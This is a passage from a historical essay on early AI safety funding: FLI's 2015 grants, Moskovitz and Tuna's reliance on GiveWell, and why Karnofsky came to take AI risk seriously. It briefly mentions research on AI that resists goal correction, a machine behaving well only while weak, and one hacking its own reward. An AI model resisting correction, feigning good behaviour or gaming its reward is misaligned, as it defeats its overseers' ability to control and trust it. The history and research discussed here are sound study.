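| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | A research centre on AI strategy, shared with Cambridge | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Value alignment | $342,727 |
| Francesca Rossi, Padova | Ethical limits on decisions made jointly by people and machines | $275,000 |
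| Percy Liang, Stanford | Predicting and detecting failures | $255,160 |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Aligning superintelligence with human interests | $250,000 |
| Stefano Ermon, Stanford | Reliable reasoning under uncertainty | $250,000 |

The published totals differ slightly. The annual report gives $7.1 million, while Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. The awards listed in the annual report add up to $6,704,830. The $7.1 million may be the money available, since Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 come to almost $7.2 million. The $11 million in the headline of Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* evidently includes Open Philanthropy's grant and the whole of Musk's pledge.

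CSER had said in January that most of the money would go to technical research, and it did. Of the 32 individual projects, 25 were technical if one excludes those on law, ethics, economics, weapons policy, forecasting and strategy. Those 25 received about $4.0 million, or 60% of the total. Bostrom's centre received another 22%. University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) described the centre's work as both policy and technical research, so the technical share could be somewhat higher.

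### Proofs, experience and human mistakes

Some of the projects came directly from the worries of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. MIRI planned to study simple models of a machine that would not resist when its programmers tried to correct its goals. A Cambridge project received $36,750 to work on a related problem, which arises when a machine changes its own code only if it can prove that the new version will act safely. The new version will rely on proofs too, so the old one must establish that those proofs are reliable. But the logician Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent proof system above a certain strength can prove its own consistency, and an inconsistent system can prove that any action is safe. A machine using such a system therefore can't easily show that whatever its successor proves safe really is safe.

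A group at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA received $196,650 for nearly the opposite approach. Its researchers thought that proofs depended on unrealistic assumptions about the world, so they proposed machines that would change themselves in small, reversible steps and keep only the changes that experience supported. This avoids the logical puzzle but is open to Bostrom's objection that a machine might behave well only while it was weak. FLI funded both approaches, which was sensible because nobody knew whether either would work.

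Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 to study how a machine could learn what people want from what they do. Existing methods assumed that people always choose the best way to reach their goals, so a machine might infer that someone who put off writing a thesis for months didn't want to finish it. Evans wanted methods that allowed for procrastination, impulsiveness and bad planning.

Other grants had little to do with superintelligence and funded research on legal liability for robots, the effect of AI on jobs, and human control of autonomous weapons. *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer* (Vanian, 2015), published in Fortune, described the disasters in question as practical rather than the Hollywood kind, and gave the example of who should get the ticket when a robot runs a red light. This breadth helped make the subject respectable, but it also meant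 that people could hear about the programme without learning what had frightened Musk.

### Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000

Open Philanthropy, which advised Moskovitz and Tuna on their giving, had named AI risk as a priority in March 2015. Its programme officer Howie Lempel, who had been in Puerto Rico, reviewed the first proposals with Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to the organisation. They concluded that $6 million would not cover all the promising ones. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI that it planned to add at least $1 million. In late June its representatives attended the meeting where the panel chose the winners, and they decided that $1,186,000 would pay for every proposal the panel considered among the strongest. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* (2015) dates the award to August.

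Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why Musk's money alone was not enough. He had capped his share of the round at $6 million and required FLI to spend it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Each one-year project that FLI funded in the first year therefore left money for the second and third years that FLI could not use. Open Philanthropy's grant had no such limit, and Lempel helped spread some projects over a longer period. Musk's restriction may be why the awards came to less than the money available.

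Open Philanthropy was pleased with the applicants and the panel's choices, but it complained that FLI was asking it for money while also advising it on how good the proposals were. Open Philanthropy's staff also found significantly fewer very strong proposals in the first round than FLI's estimate had led them to expect.

They were also unhappy about the budgets. FLI had advised finalists that a $100,000 project was much more likely to succeed than a $250,000 one, which was more likely to succeed than a $500,000 one. Some strong applicants from leading institutions then withdrew. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was one reason the winners did so little work on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Only one of the 32 project titles mentions a deep network. In hindsight this was a serious gap, because deep learning is the basis of today's most capable AI systems.

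### What the grants achieved

Daniel Dewey, who had helped to run the grants for FLI, later joined Open Philanthropy to lead its work on AI. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) includes his judgments of the projects. He thought that four were particularly likely to help the field grow, and that another nine were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. He picked out only these 13 of the 37 projects, though he had reason to be generous. However, he had little confidence in these judgments and had not studied the projects in depth.

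Without Open Philanthropy's money, FLI would probably have had to reject about eight of the winners or cut other grants to pay for them. By 2017, six of those eight projects had gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. Amodei also seems to have influenced the selection. He argued for 11 proposals that Open Philanthropy thought would otherwise have failed in the first round. Ten advanced, and four won grants. Lempel thought the results were worth the money but was less sure they were worth the time he had spent.

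FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or joined. It is harder to say how much of this work was new. Open Philanthropy had become more concerned that academics who wanted grants might relabel their existing work as safety research and carry on as before. On the phone in December 2014, Musk had raised a similar worry that people building AI recklessly might adopt the "safety" label without changing what they did.

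The letter may also have helped interest other funders. Tegmark had complained that government agencies gave essentially no support to this kind of research, but an official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of the letter. Russell argued that one of the foundation's calls for proposals should include language similar to FLI's.

FLI had planned to spend the remaining $4 million on whichever areas proved most promising. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave it another $100,000, mainly to help it run a further call for technical proposals. It isn't clear how much of Musk's $4 million went into that round, or whether he paid his whole pledge.

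## How did Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna come to rely on GiveWell?

The $1,186,000 that Open Philanthropy added to Musk's grants came from Moskovitz and Tuna. They had started working with GiveWell in 2011 because they admired how its staff compared charities, a reason unrelated to AI. In 2015, some of those staff recommended funding work on AI risk. Tuna has since said that she didn't fully share their urgency at the time, and Moskovitz has said that he used to dismiss the danger as science fiction.

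### A fortune without a cause

Moskovitz and Tuna met on a blind date in 2009. He had left Facebook the year before to start Asana, which makes software for organising work, and she was a reporter at the Wall Street Journal. In December 2010 they signed the Giving Pledge, a campaign in which Bill Gates and Warren Buffett ask billionaires to promise most of their wealth to charity. According to a biography of Tuna on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, they were the youngest couple to have signed it.

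Moskovitz was busy running Asana, so Tuna left the Journal in 2011 to work out where the money should go. In *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz*, Cha (2014) reported for the Washington Post that friends in Silicon Valley told her to choose a cause she cared about. They mentioned Google's Sergey Brin, who carries a gene that raises his risk of Parkinson's disease and had given $150 million to fight it. Tuna thought that donors who simply followed their passions were "leaving a lot of opportunity for impact on the table".

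Tuna preferred the approach in *The Life You Can Save*, by the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues that people in rich countries should give more because they can do so at little cost to themselves. The book introduced her to GiveWell, and around the same time a mutual friend introduced her to Karnofsky. In *Guest post from Cari Tuna*, Tuna (2011) wrote that GiveWell's rigour and openness had struck her right away.

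In *A Letter From Our Founders*, Moskovitz and Tuna call an early conversation with Karnofsky a turning point. He told them that iodine deficiency is a leading cause of intellectual disability worldwide, and that adding iodine to salt easily prevents it. They had always taken iodised salt for granted, and now wondered how many other problems like this there were. It was a very good example because, unlike AI risk, the problem has a known cause and a cheap remedy, and anyone can measure the result.

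Tuna joined GiveWell's board in April 2011, a month before Karnofsky's phone call with Tallinn. That December, Good Ventures gave to the two charities GiveWell ranked highest. The Against Malaria Foundation received $500,000, and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative received half as much. Good Ventures also gave $50,000 to GiveWell.

### "Act as a single team"

Tuna spent about a year talking to other philanthropists, charities and advisers, and decided that GiveWell was the closest match. In June 2012, Karnofsky (2012) announced in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* that the two organisations would "act as a single team" wherever their interests overlapped, keeping one list of priorities and dividing the work. Each kept full authority over its own money and would make its own choice if they couldn't agree, though Karnofsky said this had not happened so far. He also admitted that the arrangement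 was unusual, and said this might be because it was a bad idea.

GiveWell had become known for recommending charities with strong evidence behind them. In September 2012 it reported that it was also exploring projects that were speculative and hard to evaluate, and was considering whether to pay more attention to major donors. The joint project was first called GiveWell Labs and became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014.

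At first, Tuna did much of the research herself. In 2014 she and Karnofsky were two of the four people working on it full time. The team's main tool was a spreadsheet of hundreds of causes, including malaria, marijuana policy and nuclear security, which had grown from a list Tuna started in 2011. For each one, a researcher phoned a few experts and read a few papers. If the cause looked promising, the team might spend months on it and talk to as many as 50 people.

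Tuna later handed over more of this work. Good Ventures has no staff of its own and gives out its money on the advice of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

### Why asteroids failed the test

The team judged each cause by its importance, neglectedness and tractability. Cha describes these as simple questions about how many lives a problem affects and how much, how many others are already working on it, and whether anyone can solve it. Effective altruists often define them so that they can be multiplied:

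- **Importance** is the good done by solving 1% of the problem.
- **Tractability** is the percentage of the problem that people would solve if they put 1% more resources into it.
- **Neglectedness** is the percentage by which one more dollar increases those resources.

Multiplying the three scores gives the good done by one more dollar, so a cause that scores close to zero on any of them is usually a poor choice, even if it does well on the other two. Existing funding matters because a million dollars doubles the resources of a field that has a million, but adds only 1% to a field that has a hundred million.

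Asteroids were one of the couple's first ideas, because they wanted to consider anything that could "seriously derail humanity's progress". Cha gives the odds, presumably per year, as 1 in 100 million for an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs and 1 in 700,000 for a smaller global catastrophe. If the larger impact killed all of the roughly seven billion people alive, that would average 70 deaths a year. If the smaller one killed a tenth of humanity, it would add another 1,000. Malaria kills hundreds of thousands every year, so asteroids matter mainly to someone who also counts future generations, as Tuna said she wanted to.

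Asteroid risk is tractable, since astronomers can find large asteroids and follow their orbits. But it is not very neglected, because NASA already tracks the big ones. The team concluded, "Basically, NASA has this covered." In 2008 Carl Shulman had used asteroids as an example of a risk that donors could measure and reduce, but by these criteria, working on them was still a poor use of a donor's money.

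AI risk had almost the opposite profile. Very few people were funding work on it and the possible harm was enormous, but nobody could show that more money would help. Karnofsky had questioned its tractability in 2012, when he argued that the Singularity Institute's work would probably have no effect. The team knew from the three tests what it had to estimate, but it still had to rely on its own judgment.

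Cha's article appeared on December 26, 2014, a week before the Puerto Rico conference. AI was still one item on a list with supervolcanoes and antibiotic resistance, and biosecurity looked more promising. Three months later, Open Philanthropy named AI risk a priority.

### Trusting other people to choose

Moskovitz and Tuna trusted GiveWell's method for choosing causes and the staff who used it, which led them to fund work on AI risk, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare. If the staff had decided that AI was a poor cause, the couple would probably have funded something else without having to change their own views. Tallinn, by contrast, accepted an argument about AI and then gave money to the people who had made it.

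Moskovitz left most of the work to Tuna, who came to rely on Karnofsky's team. The team in turn hired specialists. Karnofsky told O'Neil (2015), in *Wringing the Most Good Out of a Facebook Fortune*, that nobody could really understand the project's criminal justice grants without knowing why it had trusted Chloe Cockburn to lead that work.

The best argument for delegating is that no donor can become an expert on malaria, prisons and machine learning. Tallinn had needed most of a year to read about AI risk alone. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 Stanford PACS interview, Tuna said that grantmakers with deep expertise are best placed to notice both risks and opportunities. Delegating also keeps a donor's own preferences from limiting what she funds. Tuna said her heart had been in global health for most of her time in philanthropy, so she might never have funded work on AI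 if she had taken her friends' advice to follow her passion.

But the couple still had to decide whom to trust. Tuna could compare GiveWell's conclusions about malaria nets with trial results, which gave her good evidence that its staff reasoned carefully, but much weaker evidence that they could predict the future of a technology. Huw Price had faced a similar problem when he wondered how seriously to take a software engineer's fear of AI.

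Ted Miguel, who ran a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, told O'Neil that it was very hard to develop expertise in so many unrelated areas. Open Philanthropy could hire a specialist for each one, but generalists still had to choose the areas and the specialists. William Schambra of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, called it "a total crock" to calculate how many future lives a donor could save by preventing catastrophes, and said hardly anyone would find this kind of philanthropy compelling. He may be right that it has little appeal, but that doesn't show that the causes it supports are bad ones.

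A donor who delegates may also be too busy to argue when the staff seem wrong. In October 2025, Moskovitz said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety* that he had sometimes disagreed with Open Philanthropy's programme officers but had no time to argue his side. This was partly why he had stepped down as Asana's chief executive that year. The staff, in turn, depended on Moskovitz and Tuna, who for years provided nearly all the money they advised on and could have stopped giving it.

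In a comment on the EA Forum, Moskovitz wrote that he, Tuna and two others had always decided together how much to spend on existential risk compared with other causes. He called this one of the few decisions they made that way. He and Tuna must therefore have been willing to let spending on AI grow, even if they left individual grants to others.

### What they said about AI, and when

Moskovitz invested in AI development well before he funded AI safety work. He backed Vicarious when it launched in February 2011, according to *Strong AI Startup Raises $15M*, a Less Wrong post that quotes TechCrunch, though reports usually date his investment to 2012. The Next Web's *AI-focused Vicarious lands $15m from Dustin Moskovitz, others* (2012) also mentions an investment before the 2012 round. Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, took part in both rounds.

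The better-known investment came in August 2012, when Vicarious (2012) announced that Good Ventures LLC had led a $15 million round and that Moskovitz would join the board. Good Ventures LLC was a for-profit firm that had promised its earnings to the couple's foundation. Moskovitz said the technology could "improve all lives and revolutionize every industry". Tuna thought it essential that "the right people bring this technology into the world", which may hint at some caution. Neither mentioned any danger, though investors don't usually discuss their fears in press releases. Two years later, however, Musk said on television that he had invested in Vicarious because AI was dangerous and he wanted to keep an eye on it.

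Tuna already knew the argument by then, because she had commented on a draft of Karnofsky's essay about the Singularity Institute that spring.

Moskovitz knew that effective altruists were worried about AI, but he told Stratechery that his response at the time was "That's sci-fi". He assumed that developers would keep a powerful AI off the internet and turn it off if there was a problem. He now thinks this assumption was "so dumb", because connecting AI to the internet was the first thing developers did.

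He remained sceptical about the technology itself for several more years. He recalled that around the time OpenAI announced GPT-2, in 2019, he thought language models like it would never scale and called them "stochastic parrots". That phrase dates from 2021, so either his doubts lasted longer than he remembers or he was describing them in later language. When he reviewed his old predictions, he found they were completely wrong.

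His forum comments suggest a similar date for the change. In one, he wrote that he had moved towards expecting advanced AI sooner "in the past ~5 years". The comment is undated, but he had posted it by April 2024, and in it he mentions the disappearance of the charitable fund of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. The five years therefore began between late 2017 and early 2019, at least two years after his and Tuna's first grant for AI risk.

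By August 2023, Moskovitz could explain the danger from AI in detail. In *Dustin Moskovitz, Co-Founder of Asana and Facebook*, Ferriss (2023) interviewed him about bioweapons, misaligned AI and competition between developers. Moskovitz said he felt fairly good about OpenAI and Anthropic, but that at least ten other groups were building AI too. He also said that any developer who spent time and money on safety would fall behind.

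Moskovitz thought an AI disaster was less likely than Yudkowsky did. He admired the physicist David Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*, and agreed with Deutsch that people can solve any problem if the laws of physics allow a solution. But he pointed out that people usually have decades to solve the hardest problems, and might not have that long with AI. He also preferred not to base his case on people who might live in the distant future, because he thought the threats were close enough to affect people alive now.

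Moskovitz has also stayed enthusiastic about AI. In April 2024, he told Asana's customers that he had "never been more optimistic about our future" (Moskovitz, 2024, *How AI is Transforming Work*). But when Anthropic went public in November 2026, a deal expected to make his early stake worth billions, he worried that the company and AI in general were moving too fast for society to control (New York Times, quoted in Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*).

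Tuna has said much less about AI, but she has been clearer about how she changed her mind. She told Stanford PACS that when the funding began in 2015 she was glad to have people working on AI safety, but "didn't fully feel the urgency the way they did". She came to feel it as AI improved year after year, and because she trusted the colleagues who knew the subject best. She said no single argument had persuaded her.

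No public evidence shows that either Moskovitz or Tuna became convinced of the danger before their staff did. Tuna says the staff were convinced before she was. Moskovitz's case is less certain, because he hasn't said when he stopped dismissing the risk, and by 2015 he may have accepted it as a distant possibility. But his account is unflattering to him and fits what he said in 2012, so it is probably true. When they made their first grant for AI risk, they were relying mainly on the judgment of Karnofsky, who had advised donors against funding the Singularity Institute three years earlier.

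## What changed Holden Karnofsky's mind between 2012 and 2016?

Karnofsky changed his mind mainly because he came to believe that AI researchers had hardly considered the argument for AI risk. In 2012 he had assumed they were silent because they knew what was wrong with it. By June 2014 he suspected they didn't, and the Puerto Rico conference and the reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made him much more confident of this. In 2016 he made AI risk a major priority at Open Philanthropy.

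In 2016, Karnofsky explained the change in a long document and summarised it in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) as a shift from sceptic to advocate. People often tidy up such stories afterwards, but he and his colleagues published notes of many of their conversations from the period, and these mostly support his account.

### How much should silence count?

In 2012 Karnofsky took the experts' silence as a sign of strong objections. He also thought that if nearly everyone he spoke to found the idea silly, there was probably a good reason, even if he didn't know what it was.

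The strength of this reasoning depends on whether the experts have examined the argument. Suppose someone gives the argument a 50% chance of being sound, then notices that no expert has endorsed it. If the experts have examined it, their silence counts against it. A sound argument would probably have won some of them over, so the chance of hearing nothing might be only 10%. If they had found a serious flaw, most would have gone back to their own work without comment, so the chance might be 90%. Silence is then nine times as likely if the argument is unsound, and the chance that it is sound falls from 50% to 10%.

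If the experts have never considered the argument, they will be silent whether or not it is sound. In that case their silence isn't evidence either way, and the chance that the argument is sound stays at 50%.

An outsider usually doesn't know which is true. Let *q* be the probability that the experts have examined the argument, and assume that *q* doesn't depend on whether the argument is sound. The chance of silence is then 1 − 0.9*q* for a sound argument and 1 − 0.1*q* for an unsound one. By Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability from evidence, the chance that the argument is sound given silence is (1 − 0.9*q*) / (2 − *q*).

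| Chance that experts have examined the argument (*q*) | Chance that it is sound, given their silence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 50% | 37% |
| 10% | 48% |
| 0% | 50% |

In effect, Karnofsky started near the top of this table and moved down it. That removed a reason for doubt, but it could not raise his confidence in the argument above the 50% he would have started with, because an argument doesn't become more likely to be right when experts ignore it. To become worried, he also needed some evidence for the argument.

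Tallinn had offered Karnofsky a low value of *q* years earlier. In their *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011), Tallinn said that the AI developers he had talked to "aren't necessarily aware of these issues". But Tallinn was a donor defending the organisation he supported, and Karnofsky knew few people who could confirm Tallinn's account.

### Two arguments with MIRI

After GiveWell moved to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky began to meet more people who worked on AI and machine learning, and they told him about their colleagues. In the 2016 document published through Open Philanthropy, he recalled that most of these colleagues had no interest in the questions MIRI asked, and some were afraid of looking unserious if they discussed them. But the colleagues didn't seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger.

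That is a memory of what friends said about other people, so it isn't strong evidence by itself, but a conversation on October 27, 2013 gives it some support. Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI, along with Dario Amodei, then a biophysics postdoc at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student there. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Karnofsky called the meeting because he, Amodei and Steinhardt kept telling each other how bad MIRI's strategy was. He admitted that he didn't really know what the strategy was.

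Yudkowsky said that civilisation wasn't dealing with the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He had little hope of handing useful results to a careless AI project decades later, because he thought its designers would need to have built in safety from the start. Steinhardt thought this was more a matter of degree, and that people who did more safety research beforehand could add the results later. Amodei asked why an AI would be dangerous merely because nobody understood how one part of it, such as its vision system, worked internally.

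MIRI (2014) published a list of the disagreements. Yudkowsky had described an AI built to maximise the number of smiling faces, which fills the universe with smiling faces instead of making people happy. Steinhardt and Amodei found this kind of failure implausible. Karnofsky thought it would be best to solve the hardest safety problems later, with the help of advanced tools, so the tool argument was still important to him at the end of 2013. Yudkowsky replied that waiting might leave too little time.

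But his explanation of the experts' silence seems to have shifted. He said academics mainly lacked "cause neutrality", a willingness to choose a subject by how much good the work would do. Many of them would be good at AI safety work if someone could get them to do it. Academics who stay away for this reason haven't rejected the argument, so their absence is only weak evidence against it. Karnofsky and Amodei also thought it would be fairly easy to rally people behind safety, while Yudkowsky thought it would be hard. The 300 or so applications for Musk's money in 2015 suggest that Karnofsky and Amodei were closer to right, at least when funding was available.

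On January 16, 2014, Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser again to discuss existential risk in general. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) includes his summary and some highlights he chose. He complained about people who read "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom's short essay arguing for minimising existential risk, and immediately decided that nothing else mattered. They hadn't asked whether anyone was already working on the problem. Yudkowsky agreed that this question mattered, and that nobody should simply multiply enormous stakes by tiny probabilities.

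Karnofsky later said this conversation had helped change his view of MIRI. For years he had thought his main disagreement with its supporters was over Pascal's mugging. He now saw that the staff were willing to argue that the important scenarios had a probability of at least 1% or 10%, rather than relying on infinitesimal chances.

In January 2014, Karnofsky still didn't share Luke Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky's fears about AI. In the full transcript, Open Philanthropy's *01-16-2014 conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky* (2014), he called human-level AI "overwhelmingly likely to end up being a good thing". Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky worried that economic growth would speed up AI more than safety research, because ordinary AI work is easier to divide among many people. Karnofsky compared growth to a giant wave that was very good overall, and said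 they were worrying about one fish it was pushing along, though he allowed that they might be right about that particular effect.

Yet he was already thinking of spending money. Yudkowsky asked how much money he would need to control before he tried to fund work on dangers such as bioterrorism, nanotechnology and AI. "Less than Good Ventures has," Karnofsky answered. He thought such risks were probably neglected, but wanted to check. So he was willing to fund work on AI risk before he thought a disaster was at all likely, which suggests he didn't need to be persuaded of as much as Tallinn did.

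### What three professors said

GiveWell began a brief investigation of AI risk that month. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich among the computer scientists GiveWell consulted. Talking to them was a good way to hear any strong counterarguments.

Tom Mitchell headed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014) records his view that advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years. Computer viruses and privacy worried him more. He pointed out that many people want to write harmful viruses, but few researchers had any incentive to build an AI that threatened society. This is a good reason not to expect malice, but the alignment problem concerns accidents, which Mitchell could imagine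 only in the very long run. He also said there was little focused discussion of the subject, and that researchers should think about it at least a little.

Dietterich, of Oregon State University, saw no evidence that machines were likely to improve themselves in a runaway chain reaction. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he mentioned an intelligent assistant built for the US military that ran for only about a week before it filled its disk drives. That shows how far the systems of the time were from an intelligence explosion, but it is weaker evidence about later systems, because engineers could add storage or teach a machine to forget. Dietterich said that hardly anyone had tried teaching machines to forget. He also doubted that AI researchers were especially well placed to judge safety. He said the people who developed jet propulsion couldn't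 necessarily tell whether others would use it to break the land speed record or to build bombers.

Russell disagreed with both men about the urgency. He said in GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) that rapid progress and enormous commercial incentives meant that AI risk needed attention now. He also explained why his colleagues said so little about it:

- They associated the idea with science fiction and with people on the fringe of the field.
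- They often took warnings as an attack on their work by people who feared technology.
- They were busy with problems that mattered sooner.
- They had no technical framework for studying the question rigorously.

None of these is a counterargument. Russell had held a workshop called "The Big Picture" in the late 1990s and came away thinking that most of his colleagues had little interest in the long-term effects of major advances. A leading expert was now telling GiveWell both that *q* was low and that he thought the danger was real.

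In his 2016 account, Karnofsky listed Russell's agreement among the reactions to *Superintelligence*. He was referring to a comment that Russell wrote for Edge after the book came out. But GiveWell's notes show that Russell held much the same view months before the book was published, when he was already an adviser to the Cambridge centre that Tallinn had co-founded. So the book didn't change Russell's mind, though it may have led him to state his view more publicly.

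Karnofsky's colleagues drew different conclusions from these conversations. In June 2014 Alexander Berger, who had conducted all three, wrote GiveWell's *Potential global catastrophic risk focus areas* (2014). He ranked AI third, behind biosecurity and research on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). Most academic AI researchers did not seem to think that powerful autonomous agents would soon be a substantial risk, and Berger was inclined to defer to them. But he had not found any rigorous public assessment that supported their lack of concern, so he suggested paying for one.

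Karnofsky added a note saying that he found AI considerably more promising than Berger did. He wanted to know whether people were doing so little because they had good reason to think action unnecessary or because they were neglecting something useful. He guessed that it was neglect, and he hoped to make AI a priority. He also argued that the stakes justified some work even if the chance of success was relatively low.

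This note is the best evidence of when he changed his mind, because he wrote it before *Superintelligence* was published, when he had no later account to defend. It also shows that someone could hear the same evidence and not be persuaded, since Berger had heard the professors himself and was still inclined to defer to the majority.

### The reception of *Superintelligence*

Karnofsky called the reaction to Bostrom's book his "most dramatic update". He had skimmed it before publication and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, though more clearly and carefully. By his own account, he would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead it received much favourable attention, some of it from public figures. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. Some researchers criticised it, but he found none of the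 criticism compelling.

Researchers' response to a prominent book is a better test of the argument than their earlier silence, because the book should have prompted somebody to explain any serious flaw they had long known about. Suppose that *q* is 10%, so the argument has a 48% chance of being sound. If researchers who read it had an 80% chance of producing no strong objection to a sound argument and a 30% chance for an unsound one, then the absence of a strong objection raises the chance that it is sound to about 71%. Their failure to refute the book therefore gave Karnofsky a reason to think the argument more likely to be sound than he would have at the start, while their lack of interest could only bring him back to that starting point.

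He also noticed that no AI researcher was using his distinction between tools and agents to dismiss the risk. In 2012 he had thought the distinction probably explained their silence. GiveWell's notes include similar points from Russell and Dietterich. Russell said that an AI that only checked proofs would be less risky than one that made decisions, and Dietterich thought most factory robots had no need to think for themselves. But neither presented this as a reason not to worry about agents.

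GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, published in August 2015, described its search for good counterarguments. GiveWell had contacted senior computer scientists, sent people to Puerto Rico and read an online discussion of *Superintelligence* on Edge, which it considered representative of the objections. It found the objections "largely unconvincing". Many critics argued against the idea of a conscious machine with hostile feelings, but Bostrom and Russell were worried about a machine that faithfully pursued a badly specified goal. The weak point is that Karnofsky was judging the criticism himself, although in 2012 he had felt unqualified to judge MIRI's ideas.

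Someone who doesn't know how to build an AI can still tell when a critic is answering a different argument, so Karnofsky's judgment is more trustworthy than his lack of expertise suggests. But there may have been a better objection that nobody had taken the time to write down.

GiveWell's own doubts were more serious than most of those it had found on Edge. Narrower systems might transform the world before anyone built a general one, and tools might come before agents. A machine might hack itself to record the highest possible reward and then do little else. Progress from just below human ability to far above it might be slow, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to go from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. GiveWell still thought the danger was plausible and the stakes were large enough to justify preparing for it.

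### What Karnofsky concluded from Puerto Rico

Karnofsky's team paused its investigation when it heard about the Puerto Rico conference, and sent Steinhardt and Howie Lempel to attend. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* (March 2015) called the event "a major update". The team thought the open letter made it fairly clear that many people with relevant expertise saw real risks and wanted research on them.

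By August GiveWell was less sure how to read the letter. The signatories might have thought that losing control of an AI was worth studying, which would be a reason to take the danger seriously. Or they might have signed without really thinking about that danger or asking whether the letter covered it. GiveWell argued that the second possibility was also a reason to err on the side of concern, since people well placed to examine the problem were failing to do so.

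The second half of this argument is weaker than the first. If the signatories hadn't thought about the problem, *q* was low, and both their earlier silence and their signatures were weak evidence. That neglect could justify paying someone to investigate, but it doesn't make the danger more likely.

In 2016 Karnofsky agreed that the letter was too broad to be a clear endorsement of Bostrom's argument. He relied more on what he had heard about the conference itself, which he thought had "falsified" his earlier guess that researchers had strong unstated counterarguments. "Falsified" is a little too strong, because researchers who thought the subject was a waste of time had less reason to attend a three-day conference on it. But the organisers had brought together many of the people most likely to know of a decisive objection, and nobody seems to have raised one.

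Karnofsky then gave up the assumption behind his 2012 reasoning and concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on AI risk. The subject mixes technical and social questions, doesn't belong naturally to any branch of computer science, and has little to do with problems that researchers need to solve soon. He now thought that nobody had clearly studied it more than Bostrom and some of the staff at MIRI, who were the people making the arguments.

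### His other reasons

Progress in AI weakened the tool argument. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and learns which ones earn the most reward, so it is an agent from the start. Karnofsky began to think that a good agent might be easier to build than a good tool. Deep learning also made it very hard to see how a system reached its answers, whereas he had expected people to check a tool's reasoning before acting on it. He had recognised both problems in 2012 but thought them unlikely. He was still learning the subject in March and April 2015, when he interviewed Amodei, Steinhardt and the machine learning researcher Chris Olah, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015).

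MIRI had become better run and more focused, which removed some of Karnofsky's complaints. He also came to respect several people in effective altruism whom he had once thought too ready to accept extraordinary claims. Carl Shulman impressed him most. Shulman knew a great deal about many subjects and read other people's research as critically as GiveWell did. GiveWell (2013) had interviewed Shulman about global catastrophes, future generations and how to interest governments in the subject.

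Other causes that effective altruists favoured, such as farm animal welfare and preparing for pandemics, also did well when Karnofsky's team investigated them, which raised his opinion of the movement's judgment. So did his new belief that the movement had been right about AI, and his higher opinion of the movement in turn led him to take the case for AI risk more seriously. He acknowledged that these changes had driven each other, so they shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence.

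Karnofsky expected readers to wonder whether he had changed his mind simply because he had a new circle of friends. He lived with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute before joining Open Philanthropy, and he had heard some effective altruists' views through Beckstead. His other housemates were less involved in effective altruism, and he said he rarely saw its members socially, though he worked with many of them. He judged that his social circle had made a relatively minor difference. This is hard for anyone to judge about himself, but the strongest point in his favour is that he wrote down several of his other reasons in 2014 and 2015, before he had to defend the change.

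The last reason was more general. When Karnofsky started GiveWell, he distrusted any plan that came mainly from abstract reasoning. He thought people did better when they tried something, saw what happened and adjusted it many times. The case for AI risk relied on abstract reasoning, and nobody could test it this way.

Examples from history made Karnofsky less strict. His team looked at 100 claimed successes of philanthropy, and many impressed him more than he had expected, including some whose donors had little feedback along the way. He was also struck that Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, had used fairly simple logic to argue for abolishing slavery, giving women equal rights and ending laws against homosexual acts, when many people found such conclusions repugnant. Karnofsky had once seen a strange conclusion from a simple argument as a warning sign,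 but he now thought such an argument deserved serious attention until someone found a flaw in it.

The obvious objection is that people remember Bentham because he was right and forget the confident reasoners who were wrong. Karnofsky tried to check for this by looking for famous scientists who had been badly mistaken outside their own fields, and he found fewer than he expected. But famous scientists are also remembered because they were right. Bentham is also a limited comparison because he was arguing about how people should treat each other, while the case for AI risk depends on predicting a technology.

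### Was the cause still neglected?

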